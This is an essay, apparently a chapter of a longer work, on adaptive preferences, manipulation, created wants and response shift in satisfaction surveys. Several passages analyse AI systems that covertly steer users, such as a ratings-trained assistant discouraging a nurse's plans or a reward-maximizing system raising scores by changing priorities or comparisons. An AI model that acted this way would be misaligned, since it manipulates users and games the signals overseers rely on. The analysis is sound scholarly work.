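### Berlin and the inner citadel

Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), compares giving up unattainable desires to retreating into an inner citadel. Threatening a man's property or family doesn't work if he no longer cares about them. Berlin also compares the strategy to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. Few people would call a man healed by this, even if he has trained himself to want nothing that requires a leg and so doesn't miss it.

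Berlin argued, and Elster agreed, that freedom should not be defined as the ability to do what one wants. By that definition, a prisoner who has ten wishes and is allowed two of them by his guards is 20% free. If he gives up the other eight, he becomes 100% free without leaving his cell. The result is the same whoever removes the wishes, so conditioning by a tyrant, or by a "hidden persuader" who works on customers, would count as liberation.

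Berlin doesn't think people who choose the training for themselves become freer, even though no tyrant has conditioned them. He accepts that self-denial can bring integrity and serenity, but compares it to locking oneself indoors to escape an enemy. A man who does this is freer than he would be as the enemy's captive, though less free than if he had defeated the enemy.

Epictetus can partly answer Berlin. The Stoic prisoner has no more options than before, but he is harder to threaten, so his guards have lost much of their hold over him. Conditioned subjects don't gain this protection, because they want the life the tyrant supplies and he can control them by threatening to take it away. Self-chosen training therefore makes people more independent in one way, even if Berlin is right that it doesn't enlarge their political freedom.

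People may not choose the training freely. Berlin observes that they tend to retreat to the inner citadel when the outside world is especially cruel or unjust. He suggests that the fall of the Greek democracies to Macedon had something to do with the rise of Stoicism, and he finds a similar retreat in Germany after the Thirty Years War. Turning inward may be wise for someone who has no other option, but a ruler who took away the other options deserves no credit for that.

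Berlin also says that the logical end of removing everything that can hurt us is suicide. This is unfair to some of those who taught people to want less. The Buddha counted the craving for non-existence among the cravings to give up, and Epicurus thought that a wise person neither fears death nor finds life a burden.

### What makes influence manipulative

Berlin thought that a reformer who steers people towards goals they can't see treats them as objects, even if he does it for their benefit. But teachers and friends also influence what people want, and not all of them are manipulators. One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine. It is hard to decide what counts as bypassing. If the influence has to skip deliberation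 entirely, nagging and guilt trips aren't manipulation, but if any appeal to something other than reasons counts, dressing smartly for a job interview is manipulation too.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, explains part of the appeal of this definition. If a person knows about the influence and goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Requiring manipulation to be hidden distinguishes it from both persuasion and coercion.

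But some manipulation isn't hidden. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. He tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear, and although she knows exactly what he is doing, she eventually feels so guilty that she cancels.

Klenk himself sees manipulation as careless influence. Manipulators don't care whether their method shows people a good reason to comply, as long as it works. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* applies this to YouTube's "watch next" feature, which selects videos for their effect, regardless of whether a viewer has any reason to watch them. This account suits software because it doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. It is harder to apply to Mike, who thinks Janice ought to feel guilty for worrying her parents. If he sincerely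 thinks their fear is a good reason for her to stay at home, he may not be indifferent to her reasons, although his behaviour still seems manipulative.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, propose four marks to look for in software:

- **Incentive.** The system earns more reward in training if it changes people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
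- **Intent.** The system acts as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective, so that the influence isn't an accident.
- **Covertness.** People don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** People end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Each mark has problems. A system may have an incentive but never act on it, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. Asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Judging harm requires deciding which changes are good and what would have happened without the system. Dropping the harm requirement, however, would make the definition too broad. For example, a tutoring program that chooses exercises to improve pupils' mathematics has an incentive to change their beliefs, and it has to change them to be useful.

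Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential to manipulation. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. Janice's case doesn't fit this scheme well, because she gave in unwillingly but could still have gone to New York.

### Teacher, therapist, master and assistant

The four cases below all involve someone helping others to want less. They differ in ways that the accounts of manipulation don't fully capture.

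| | Did the pupil ask for it? | Is the aim open? | Who gains? | Could the influencer remove the obstacle? | Can the pupil leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stoic teaches a man who keeps losing elections | Yes | Yes | The pupil, and the teacher through his fee | No | Yes |
| A therapist treats a woman who misses a violent ex-partner | Yes | Yes | The client, and the therapist through her fee | No | Yes |
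| A master preaches contentment to slaves who want freedom | No | Fairly obvious | The master | Yes | No |
| An assistant talks a user out of an expensive film course | She asked only for advice | Unclear | Possibly the developer | Partly | Yes |

The Stoic gives arguments, says what he hopes to achieve and presumably believes what he teaches, so he isn't a manipulator on any of the accounts. Now suppose the pupil's political rival is secretly paying the Stoic. The arguments are just as good, but the pupil would have examined them more suspiciously if he had known. The teacher's intentions are now hidden, and he is careless in Klenk's sense if he would have used any argument that kept the pupil out of politics. Or suppose nobody is paying the teacher, but the pupil loses because he speaks badly, and the teacher is an expert in rhetoric. If the teacher recommended contentment without mentioning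 speaking lessons, he would be leaving out a reason his pupil would want to hear.

Much of the therapist's work consists of exercises rather than argument. She might have her client put away photographs, or practise turning her attention elsewhere when she misses the man. The broad version of the bypassing account would classify this as manipulation, which seems mistaken because the client understands the exercises and wants their effect. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software, using the example of someone who asks a recommender system to get her more interested in mathematics.

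The therapist might instead secretly exaggerate how much the man despises her client. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a friend manipulates a woman to keep her from going back to an abusive partner. The manipulation may be justified overall, but an honest way of stopping her would have been better. Breakey's distinctions also suggest a practical drawback, since exaggeration may produce scorn without removing the desire, and the scorn could disappear the first time the man calls.

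Therapy looks much worse when the person paying for it could remove the obstacle himself. Suppose an employer offers the same kind of exercises to underpaid staff to help them stop wanting a raise. The sessions are voluntary, everyone knows who is paying, and the exercises work. The staff may even be happier. But the employer could raise their pay instead, and he saves money if they stop asking.

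The master's position is an extreme version of the employer's, yet it is surprisingly hard to classify as manipulation under the existing accounts. If he quotes Epictetus accurately, he is offering reasons. His influence isn't hidden, because the slaves can easily guess why he wants them to be content. If he is sincere, and would give his own children the same advice, he isn't indifferent to whether the reasons are good. Whether the sermon harms the slaves depends on what would have happened without it. If they would have stayed enslaved anyway, it may spare them some misery, but if they would have escaped, it keeps them enslaved.

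Some of what the master preaches may still be manipulation. If he teaches the slaves that their wishes don't matter, he encourages what Breakey calls resignation. But the main fault is that freedom is beyond the slaves' power only because he keeps it from them. Another slave could give the same sermon without doing anything wrong. This fits the philosopher Sophie Gibert's view that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates some other right. The master violates the slaves' rights whether or not he manipulates them, and he uses the sermon to make those violations easier.

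He could also say nothing and leave the slaves to lose hope on their own. Some philosophers distinguish between manipulating a person's mind and manipulating her situation, and Barnhill includes cases in which someone changes another person's attitudes by limiting her options. This describes the provider who cancels all the trips and waits.

Suppose a nurse asks an AI assistant whether to spend her savings on a film course, and after an hour she decides that an evening class would suit her just as well. If the assistant gave her an accurate picture of the costs and her prospects, including any scholarships, it persuaded rather than manipulated her. But if its training rewarded approval, and users who give up expensive plans tend to leave in a better mood and give higher ratings, it has an incentive to talk people out of such plans. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone can be kept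 from flying just by being told about real, recent plane crashes. The assistant could likewise discourage the nurse without lying, by mentioning only the graduates who never found work.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. The nurse may know that the company trains its assistant on ratings but not suspect that this affected its advice about film school. Carroll and colleagues don't think there is a general answer to how much a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert. The paper also cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which assistants with hidden incentives changed users' beliefs, at least briefly, during everyday conversations about advice.

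It is unclear whether the assistant intends anything, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters. Some would say that software can manipulate people without intending to, or can do something that only resembles manipulation. Others would ask whether the developers were careless, since they may not have checked how their system gets its high ratings.

Being able to close the conversation at any time does little to protect the nurse if she has no reason to doubt the advice. The developers are better placed to check it. They could have the assistant advise two simulated users with the same ambition, one with poor prospects and one with a scholarship and a job waiting for her. If it talked both of them out of the course, it would be manipulating them on Klenk's account, even if everything it told them was true.

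## Wants created by those who supply them

Unlike Epictetus, who taught people to want less, most sellers would like their customers to want more. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that when producers create the wants they satisfy, they weaken the usual case for producing more goods, which is that people want them.

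### Galbraith's demons

Galbraith imagined demons that attack a man every morning and make him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. It would make sense to find him the goods, however odd. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

Galbraith thought that in rich societies the process of production creates many of the wants it satisfies, and he called this the dependence effect. It can work passively, as when one person buys a new car and the neighbours then want one, or deliberately, through the advertising that firms budget for when they launch a product. He concluded that people at a higher level of production may be no better off than people at a lower one. Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods and its people want 120. If output rises to 150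 and advertising raises wants to 170, more wants are satisfied, but people are still 20 units short.

He also argued that if advertising can create a want, the want can't be very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

### Hayek's reply

The British politician C. A. R. Crosland, who reviewed the book for *Partisan Review* (1958), thought this went too far. He argued that few people spontaneously wanted immunisation against typhoid or diphtheria, so governments had to campaign for it, but that didn't make it unimportant. He had felt no desire for opera at eighteen and was glad that other people had given him one. He thought Galbraith needed only the common-sense point that extra goods matter less to rich people than to poor ones.

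Friedrich Hayek made the same objection at greater length in a 1961 essay, which the Mises Institute reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He agreed that most wants come from other people. Innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. But he argued that if this made a want unimportant, literature would be worthless, because nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them. He saw nothing wrong with schools trying to give children a taste for poetry.

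Hayek also accused Galbraith of blurring two claims, that producers influence what people want and that they determine it. He accepted the first but denied that any one producer can determine wants, because each competes with rivals who are pushing other goods, and consumers also learn from one another's experience. He admitted that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

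### What survives of the complaint

Hayek is right that a learned want can matter as much as an innate one, but his example doesn't answer Galbraith's point about evidence. If a publisher creates a taste for novels and then satisfies it, this doesn't show that readers are better off than if they had never acquired the taste, unless every new satisfied desire is a benefit, as proactive theorists think. The better case for novels is that people enjoy them and learn from them. Similarly, the case for immunisation is that it prevents diphtheria, whether or not anyone wanted it beforehand.

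The evidence that a want is good for people is especially weak when a supplier chooses the want for its own gain. A company that teaches people to love puzzle books might have taught them to love jigsaws if jigsaws had been more profitable, so its choice is very little evidence of what would improve its customers' lives. A teacher who loves poetry, by contrast, would presumably be happy for her pupils to borrow the books from a library. A want created for profit may still be a good one. Firms advertised washing machines for profit too, and Crosland pointed out that the machines spared people a great deal of drudgery. *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, by Beshears, Choi and colleagues, lists marketing among five factors that make people's choices less likely to match their actual interests.

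Hayek's reply also depends on consumers seeing rival offers and each other's choices. If the ten would-be travellers had only one provider, which dealt with each privately, they would have neither protection. A personal video feed may be closer to that situation than the shop displays and catalogues Hayek had in mind.

### Advertising as something people consume

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, avoid the problem of created wants by denying that advertising changes tastes. They treat an advertisement as one more thing people consume. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* explains the idea with popcorn, which people want more when they go to the cinema. Economists call films and popcorn complements, meaning that having one makes the other more attractive, and don't usually infer that the film has changed anyone's tastes. Becker and Murphy argue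 that advertisements and the products they promote are complements too.

Becker and Murphy call an advertisement a good if people would pay to see it and a bad if they would have to be paid to see it. They think most television and radio advertisements are bads, and that the programmes compensate people for sitting through the advertisements. Some advertisements make people anxious or envious and still sell the product.

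Suppose a man gets 10 units of satisfaction from his old shoes. A new pair would give him 12, but paying for it would take away 3, so he keeps the old ones. Then an advertisement makes his old shoes seem shabby, and they now give him only 5. He buys the new pair and ends up with 9. Buying was the right decision once he had seen the advertisement, but he would have been better off never seeing it. The economist John Quiggin points out in *Becker and Murphy on advertising* (2006) that advertisements like this fit Becker and Murphy's theory just as well as ones that make a product more enjoyable. He concludes that most advertising is a bad by their own test.

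The provider's persuasion would probably fail the test too, since the people who wanted a trip would have demanded a lot of money to sit through something that would make them settle for a puzzle book. But people can't name a price for an influence they don't notice. The theory also requires one fixed set of tastes for judging life with and without the advertisement. If the influence changes those tastes, there is no single standard for comparing the two.

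### Welfare economics with changing tastes

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) asks how economists, who judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, can judge one that changes those preferences. His answer depends on preferences being adaptive, by which he means that people value their actual situation more highly, compared with the alternatives, than they would if they were living in one of the alternatives. This definition is broader than Elster's because it includes coming to like new things as well as giving up on unattainable ones.

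The invented numbers below show how much a woman would value three ways of spending her evenings. Each row gives her tastes once she is used to one of the three. The numbers can be compared only within a row, because von Weizsäcker doesn't think satisfaction can be compared across different tastes.

| What she is used to | Television | A little piano | Daily piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 5 | 6 | 3 |
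| A little piano | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Daily piano | 2 | 5 | 9 |

By her earlier tastes, television beats daily piano by 5 to 3. By her later tastes, daily piano beats television by 9 to 2.

Von Weizsäcker compares the two by looking at the steps between them. The woman would refuse to go straight from television to daily practice. But she would gladly try a little piano, which she values at 6 against 5 for television, and once used to that she would gladly play daily, at 7 against 6. She would then not want to go back. He calls such a sequence an improvement path, and shows that under certain technical conditions these paths never return to their starting point if preferences are adaptive. An economist can therefore rank daily piano above television. This result is not guaranteed for people who crave novelty, such as Elster's trader, who welcomed every exchange while his holdings shrank.

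In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg doubts that an improvement path always leads somewhere better. He accepts that people might happily agree to become pianists by degrees, but points out that they also acquire habits of drinking and smoking. If the columns of the table were no alcohol, a glass at weekends and a bottle a day, the same numbers would rank the bottle a day highest. Vanberg also worries that the ranking could justify coercion. If daily piano really is better, a policymaker might force the woman to take it up at once, as parents do with children. He thinks economists who care about people choosing for themselves don't need a single correct ranking.

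A further difficulty arises when someone else controls the change. In von Weizsäcker's basic model, a person's tastes depend on what they have already consumed. A provider who could change tastes directly might make a traveller prefer a puzzle book to her ticket, charge her to swap them, then restore her old preference and charge her to swap back. A provider who couldn't change her tastes directly might still decide where she ended up by choosing which small steps to offer her.

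### Choosing a convenient worldview

The woman at the piano doesn't choose her tastes directly. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, people do. They adopt worldviews, which affect how much they value the things they might do. Someone considering a new worldview thinks about what she would do if she adopted it, and judges that choice from both points of view:

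score = (1 − λ) × its value under the new worldview + λ × its value under the present one

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her present worldview. Someone with a flexible mindset has a low λ.

Suppose an ambitious lawyer values her demanding job at 6 and an easier one at 1. If she became contented, she would value the demanding job at 3 and the easier one at 10, and would switch jobs. Staying ambitious scores 6. If λ, the weight on her current preferences, is 0.3, becoming contented scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, so she changes her outlook. If λ is 0.5, becoming contented scores 5.5, so she stays ambitious.

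She might still become contented in two steps, though she would reject the change in one. Suppose there is also an easygoing outlook that values the demanding job at 7 and the easier one at 8. If she adopts it halfway, she will value the two jobs at 6.5 and 4.5, so she will keep the demanding one and like it a little more. With λ at 0.5, this scores 6.25, which is higher than staying as she is. She now also values the easier job more than before, so becoming contented scores 7.25, against 6.5 for staying put.

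This version assumes that she looks only one step ahead. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues (2020) prove related results for people who foresee the whole sequence. If another worldview would make such a person happier whatever she did, she can move towards it in stages and keep her old way of life until the last stage.

AI researchers have since used the theory to simulate the users of a recommender system, and it also helps explain why people might talk themselves into wanting what is convenient. AIER's *What preferences do you want?*, a popular economics article, even recommends the habit, arguing that it is irrational for a poor person to cultivate expensive tastes. That may be sensible advice from a friend, but a law firm could use the same process to move the lawyer into a cheaper post. The firm would choose the starting point by encouraging the easygoing outlook, and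 she would then make each change herself.

### Lukes on power without grievances

Steven Lukes treats this kind of influence as a form of power. He first published the argument in 1974 and expanded it in a second edition, *Power* (2005). Understanding Society's *Lukes on power* (2010) explains that he was adding to two earlier views. In the first, power meant winning open disputes. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep issues from being discussed in public. Lukes added the power to shape what people believe and want, so that they willingly act against their own interests.

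An employer could use any of the three methods to keep wages low. He could reject the staff's demand for a raise, keep pay off the agenda of every meeting, or convince them that decent people don't care about money. The last method leaves no dispute for an observer to notice. If Lukes is right, a lack of complaints doesn't show that people's interests have been respected.

It is difficult to say what those interests are. According to Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power part 5* (2013), one of the main criticisms is that Lukes defines them by hypothetical desires, roughly what people would want if nobody had power over them. An observer then has to decide what that would be. The staff might really prefer a friendly workplace to higher pay, and someone who was sure they had been manipulated could dismiss anything they said to the contrary.

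Lukes therefore needs an account of people's interests that doesn't depend on their present wants. Their earlier wants or a list like Nussbaum's could provide one, though each has problems. Without such an account, an observer can still say that the employer had a motive to change what the staff wanted and the means to do it. That is a good reason not to take their contentment as proof that the pay is fair, but it isn't enough to show that the employer harmed them.

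## What satisfaction scores can and cannot show

An employer who says his staff are contented usually has only survey answers as evidence, and those can rise without anyone getting more of what they want. Suppose a woman rates her satisfaction with life at 5 out of 10 one year and 7 the next. Her situation may have improved, she may have come to care about different things, or she may be using the scale differently. She may also just feel more cheerful while still wanting and lacking the same things.

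### Four ways to get from 5 to 7

Suppose her satisfaction depends on only two things: seeing her sister, who lives abroad, and her life at home. She cares about both equally and rates the first at 2 and the second at 8, so the average is 5.

| What changes | Seeing her sister | Life at home | Weight on her sister | Weighted average | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
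| She visits her sister | 6 | 8 | 1/2 | 7 | 7 |
| She cares less about seeing her sister | 2 | 8 | 1/6 | 7 | 7 |
| She uses the scale differently | 2 | 8 | 1/2 | 5 | 7 |
| She is in a better mood | 2 | 8 | 1/2 | 5 | 7 |

If she cares less about her sister, the sum becomes 2 × 1/6 + 8 × 5/6 = 7, although she sees her sister no more than before. A year of working with very lonely people might change how she uses the scale, so that a life she used to call a 5 seems more like a 7. A good mood might add 2 points to any answer she gave that day. Someone who saw only the 5 and the 7 couldn't tell which of these had happened, and several could happen at once.

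### Response shift

Health researchers encountered this problem when patients with life-threatening illnesses reported that their quality of life was stable or even improving. They use the term "response shift" for a change in the meaning of people's answers. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues, who evaluated a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before, but told interviewers that it had helped. Howard's team suggested that the participants had come to judge their own dogmatism more strictly.

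In 1999, Sprangers and Schwartz proposed the working definition of response shift that later researchers have built on. It has three parts, which Vanier and colleagues illustrate with examples. Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard. Someone might rate their chronic back pain 5 out of 10, then rate the same pain 3 after suffering the far worse pain of a kidney stone. Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of life matters to a person. Friendships might become more important than physical fitness to someone permanently injured in a car crash. Reconceptualisation is a change in what a person takes the question to be about. After a depression, someone might start to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

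In the table, using the scale differently is recalibration, and caring less about her sister is reprioritisation. If she began to count singing in a choir as part of a good life, that would be reconceptualisation, and the table would need another column.

Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, object that the term covers both measurement errors and real causes of a better life. Recalibration is a measurement error, since the back hurts as much as before. But a disabled woman who comes to value exercise less and spiritual pursuits more may really be happier. Health researchers therefore tend to worry most about recalibration. Anyone worried about preference reshaping should worry at least as much about reprioritisation, because a provider who changes people's priorities may produce a real rise in satisfaction. Desire theorists disagree about whether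 that rise benefits the people whose priorities changed.

### Asking people to re-rate their past

The most common way to detect recalibration is the then-test, in which people rate their present state and then rate their earlier state again. Researchers assume that people use the same standard for both of these ratings, and calculate:

recalibration = first rating of the past − new rating of the past

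adjusted change = present rating − new rating of the past

*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain 8 before radiotherapy and 5 after it. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6. His pain therefore fell by 1 point instead of 3, and recalibration accounts for the other 2.

The method works less well for overall satisfaction. If the woman in the table had visited her sister, she would presumably still rate the previous year 5. She would now rate it 7 if she was using the scale differently, but also if she cared less about her sister, because she would be judging the old year by her new priorities. In both cases, the then-test would correctly show that her circumstances hadn't improved, but not why her answer had risen.

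It also depends on memory. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, list several other reasons why people might change their rating of the past. People may want to please the researcher, or to feel that an unpleasant treatment was worth the effort. They may also infer how they felt in the past from how they feel now and how much they think has changed. People who expect a course to improve a skill tend to remember having been worse at it than they were, even if they learned nothing.

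In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had had a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons had since reversed it for 100 of them. These former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, and about as little as members of the public who had never had one. Smith's team thinks the former patients may have relied on a theory of what such a life is like instead of remembering their own. Another possibility is that they remembered it well but judged it by the standards of people who no longer had to live that way.

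*Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a then-test study of knee surgery, concedes that no valid method exists for separating recalibration from faulty recall. The researchers disregarded differences of less than 10 points on a 100-point scale, which reduces random noise but wouldn't remove a consistent bias in memory.

### Asking people to rate someone else

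Anchoring vignettes avoid the problem of memory. People rate short descriptions of imaginary patients on the scale they use for themselves, then rate them again months later. Because the descriptions are the same, any change in the ratings must come from a change in how people judge.

The method assumes that people judge the imaginary patient by the standards they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands the description in the same way. These assumptions can conflict. Precise details help everyone imagine the same patient, but make it more likely that the patient has a problem the reader has never had. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (Topp, Heesen and colleagues, 2020) reports pretests in which people who had never had the patient's problem found it harder to empathise and used the answer categories differently.

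Topp and colleagues then had 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rate 16 vignettes, and 93 of them did so again three to six months later. Average ratings showed no significant change for 13 of the vignettes, but individuals often disagreed with their own earlier ratings. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, no vignette scored above 0.55 and nine scored below 0.40. If people's ratings of an unchanging description vary this much, researchers can't safely use them to correct those people's ratings of themselves. Comparisons between countries have problems too. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* found that both assumptions failed in a World Health Organization study of older adults in eight countries.

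A changed vignette rating can also be interpreted in more than one way. Topp and colleagues used it to look for a change in people's general frame of reference, while Sébille and colleagues treat it as a sign of reprioritisation. The rating of a vignette about someone with a good home life and a distant sister would rise from 5 to 7 in either case. In principle, researchers could distinguish the two with a vignette about someone whose family contact and home life both rate 5, since changing the weights would leave the average at 5.

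Researchers can also ask about priorities directly. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) describes an interview method in which people name the five areas of life that matter most to them, rate how each is going, and divide 100 points between them by importance. An interviewer would see the points given to the sister fall from 50 to about 17. On its own, the method can't detect recalibration.

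### How much difference response shift makes

Sawatzky and colleagues found that 130 of 150 studies had detected some response shift, but those studies tested for 4,868 separate effects and found only 793, or 16%. Typical recalibration effects were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, or about half a point on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2 points. Changes in priorities or meanings were usually smaller.

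Small shifts can alter a study's conclusions. Verdam, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes*, reviewed 173 studies, 89 of which gave enough information to compare results with and without adjusting for them. In 61 of the 89, adjusting changed the size or statistical significance of at least one result, or a decision based on it. Only 7 had a decision change. In one of those, a study of 74 knee-replacement patients, adjusting changed the cost per healthy year gained by as much as $29,167 and made the operation look cost-effective when it otherwise wouldn't have.

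Adjustment made a difference in 79% of the then-test studies, but in only 29% of those that used structural equation models, which infer response shift from changes in how people's answers relate to one another. Some of this gap may therefore come from faulty memory. The people in these reviews were mostly adjusting to illness or treatment, so the reviews tell us little about how far someone could change the answers on purpose.

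### Adaptation to illness and disability

People with serious disabilities often report a much better quality of life than others expect, a pattern researchers call the disability paradox. The review *The Psychological Burden of Neuromuscular Diseases* notes that life satisfaction can remain high even in people with severe motor impairment, and that health professionals tend to underestimate it.

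One explanation is that patients overstate their happiness on questionnaires. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tested this with 49 kidney patients who needed dialysis (blood filtering by machine) three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, all of them carried a handheld computer that prompted them to report their mood at random moments. On a scale from −2 to 2, the patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38. The patients thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, so they too seem to have overestimated how much illness affects mood.

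Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, though those who declined reported similar moods on a questionnaire. The researchers couldn't rule out that "very pleasant" meant something different to the patients. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008) addressed this problem in *Are They Really That Happy?* by asking 631 patients with lung disease or diabetes and 456 people with neither to rank 25 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis, as well as rate them. If the patients were only using higher numbers, they would have rated every condition higher without changing the order. Instead, they ranked their own illness higher than people without it did, and the researchers found no sign that they used the scale differently overall. This is good evidence against recalibration as the main explanation, but it doesn't show whether the patients' priorities had changed or whether they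 had learned that the illness was less terrible than it sounds.

Studies that follow the same people over time find that adaptation is usually incomplete. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimated that people who become disabled recover roughly 30% to 50% of the mental well-being they lose, depending on the severity of the disability. If someone's satisfaction fell from 7 to 5 and she recovered 40% of the loss, she would end up at 5.8, which is lower than before but well above the 4 an outsider might have guessed. The paradox is therefore compatible with research, cited in *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults*, that finds disabled people less happy on average than others.

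Hope can hinder adaptation. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed 71 people who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation. Over six months, life satisfaction on a seven-point scale rose from 4.06 to 4.52 among those whose operation was permanent. Among those whose operation might be reversed, it went from 4.44 to 3.95, a fall too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups had similar symptoms. Only 33 people gave usable answers at both the start and the end, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that people with worse prospects can become more satisfied than people with better ones.

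### Whose ratings should set health priorities

Health economists often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as a fraction of that. The fraction can depend on who is asked. Riis and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people put it at 0.39. Using the patients' higher rating raises the calculated benefit of treatments that keep people alive on dialysis, but lowers that of treatments that restore them to full health.

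| Benefit to a dialysis patient, for one year | Using the public's rating | Using patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping her alive on dialysis | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Restoring her to full health | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Patients know what their illness is like, and disability advocates have good reason to distrust outsiders' guesses. *Disability, Quality of Life, and Vitalism in End-of-Life Care* warns that bias against disability can affect decisions when someone other than the patient judges her quality of life. Using the public's lower ratings makes saving her life look less worthwhile, but if we use patients' ratings instead, the case for curing an illness weakens as people adapt to it. Sen's distrust of reported contentment applies to illness as much as to poverty.

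If we used patients' ratings to value saving lives and the public's ratings to value cures, the two benefits would add up to 0.56 + 0.61 = 1.17. Keeping a patient alive and curing her would then count for more than a year of full health.

Patients aren't always the more optimistic group. *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* (Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues, 2005) found that people in pain rated it as worse than people without pain did, perhaps because pain has few outward signs. "Patients" can also mean current or former patients, and these two groups disagreed sharply about colostomies.

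In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, Adler (2013) argues that happiness surveys poorly measure how well people's preferences are satisfied, partly because people differ in their preferences and in how they use the scale. He prefers surveys that ask people directly about their preferences. The colostomy study did something similar by asking how much time people would trade for better health. Someone who thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth eight in full health values that life at 0.8, and her answer doesn't depend on what "7 out of 10" means to her. Current and former patients still disagreed, so removing the rating scale doesn't settle whose preferences should count.

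### What a system could exploit

Suppose a system is rewarded for the woman's answer, minus a penalty for whatever it does. The penalty is 50 units for a visit to her sister, 4 for changing her priorities, 2 for cheering her up, and 1 for getting her to compare herself with lonelier people. Each raises her answer from 5 to 7, so the comparison earns the most after the penalty and the visit the least. The same would be true if the system were rewarded for a click or a star rating that rose equally in all four cases.

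Some of these methods need very little effort. Lacey and colleagues describe an experiment in which older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale meant perfect health for someone their age than when it meant perfect health for a 20-year-old. *A pre-illness reference reminder alters cross-sectional patient-reported outcome responses* found that patients answered a standard health questionnaire differently after being reminded of their health before they fell ill. A system that controlled what people saw before a survey could choose the comparison that produced the most favorable answers. If the results on permanent colostomies apply more widely, a provider might also raise satisfaction by announcing that there will be no more trips, ever.

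Adjusting the score with a then-test, in which people re-rate their past by their present standards, could make it more misleading. Suppose a man who wanted to travel rated his life at 5 last year. Now he wants a puzzle book, has one, and rates his life at 7. In a then-test, he might lower last year's rating to 3 because he had no puzzle books that year. His adjusted gain would be 4 points instead of 2, and a system rewarded for that gain could increase its reward further by making him remember the past as worse than it was.

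Recording people's priorities helps only if someone examines the record. The interview method multiplies each area's rating by its weight and adds up the results, as in the table's weighted averages. The total therefore rises from 5 to 7 whether the woman visits her sister or stops caring about her. An interviewer who looked at the separate weights could see the difference, but a system that received only the total would earn the same reward either way.

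## Why a system rewarded for satisfaction gains by changing preferences

The provider with the puzzle books had to compare prices and decide to change what people wanted. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that software can end up changing what people want without anyone deciding that it should. Social media companies typically train their feeds to get as many clicks as possible. Russell thought a feed could get more clicks by changing users so that their clicks were easier to predict than by learning what each user likes and showing more of it. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

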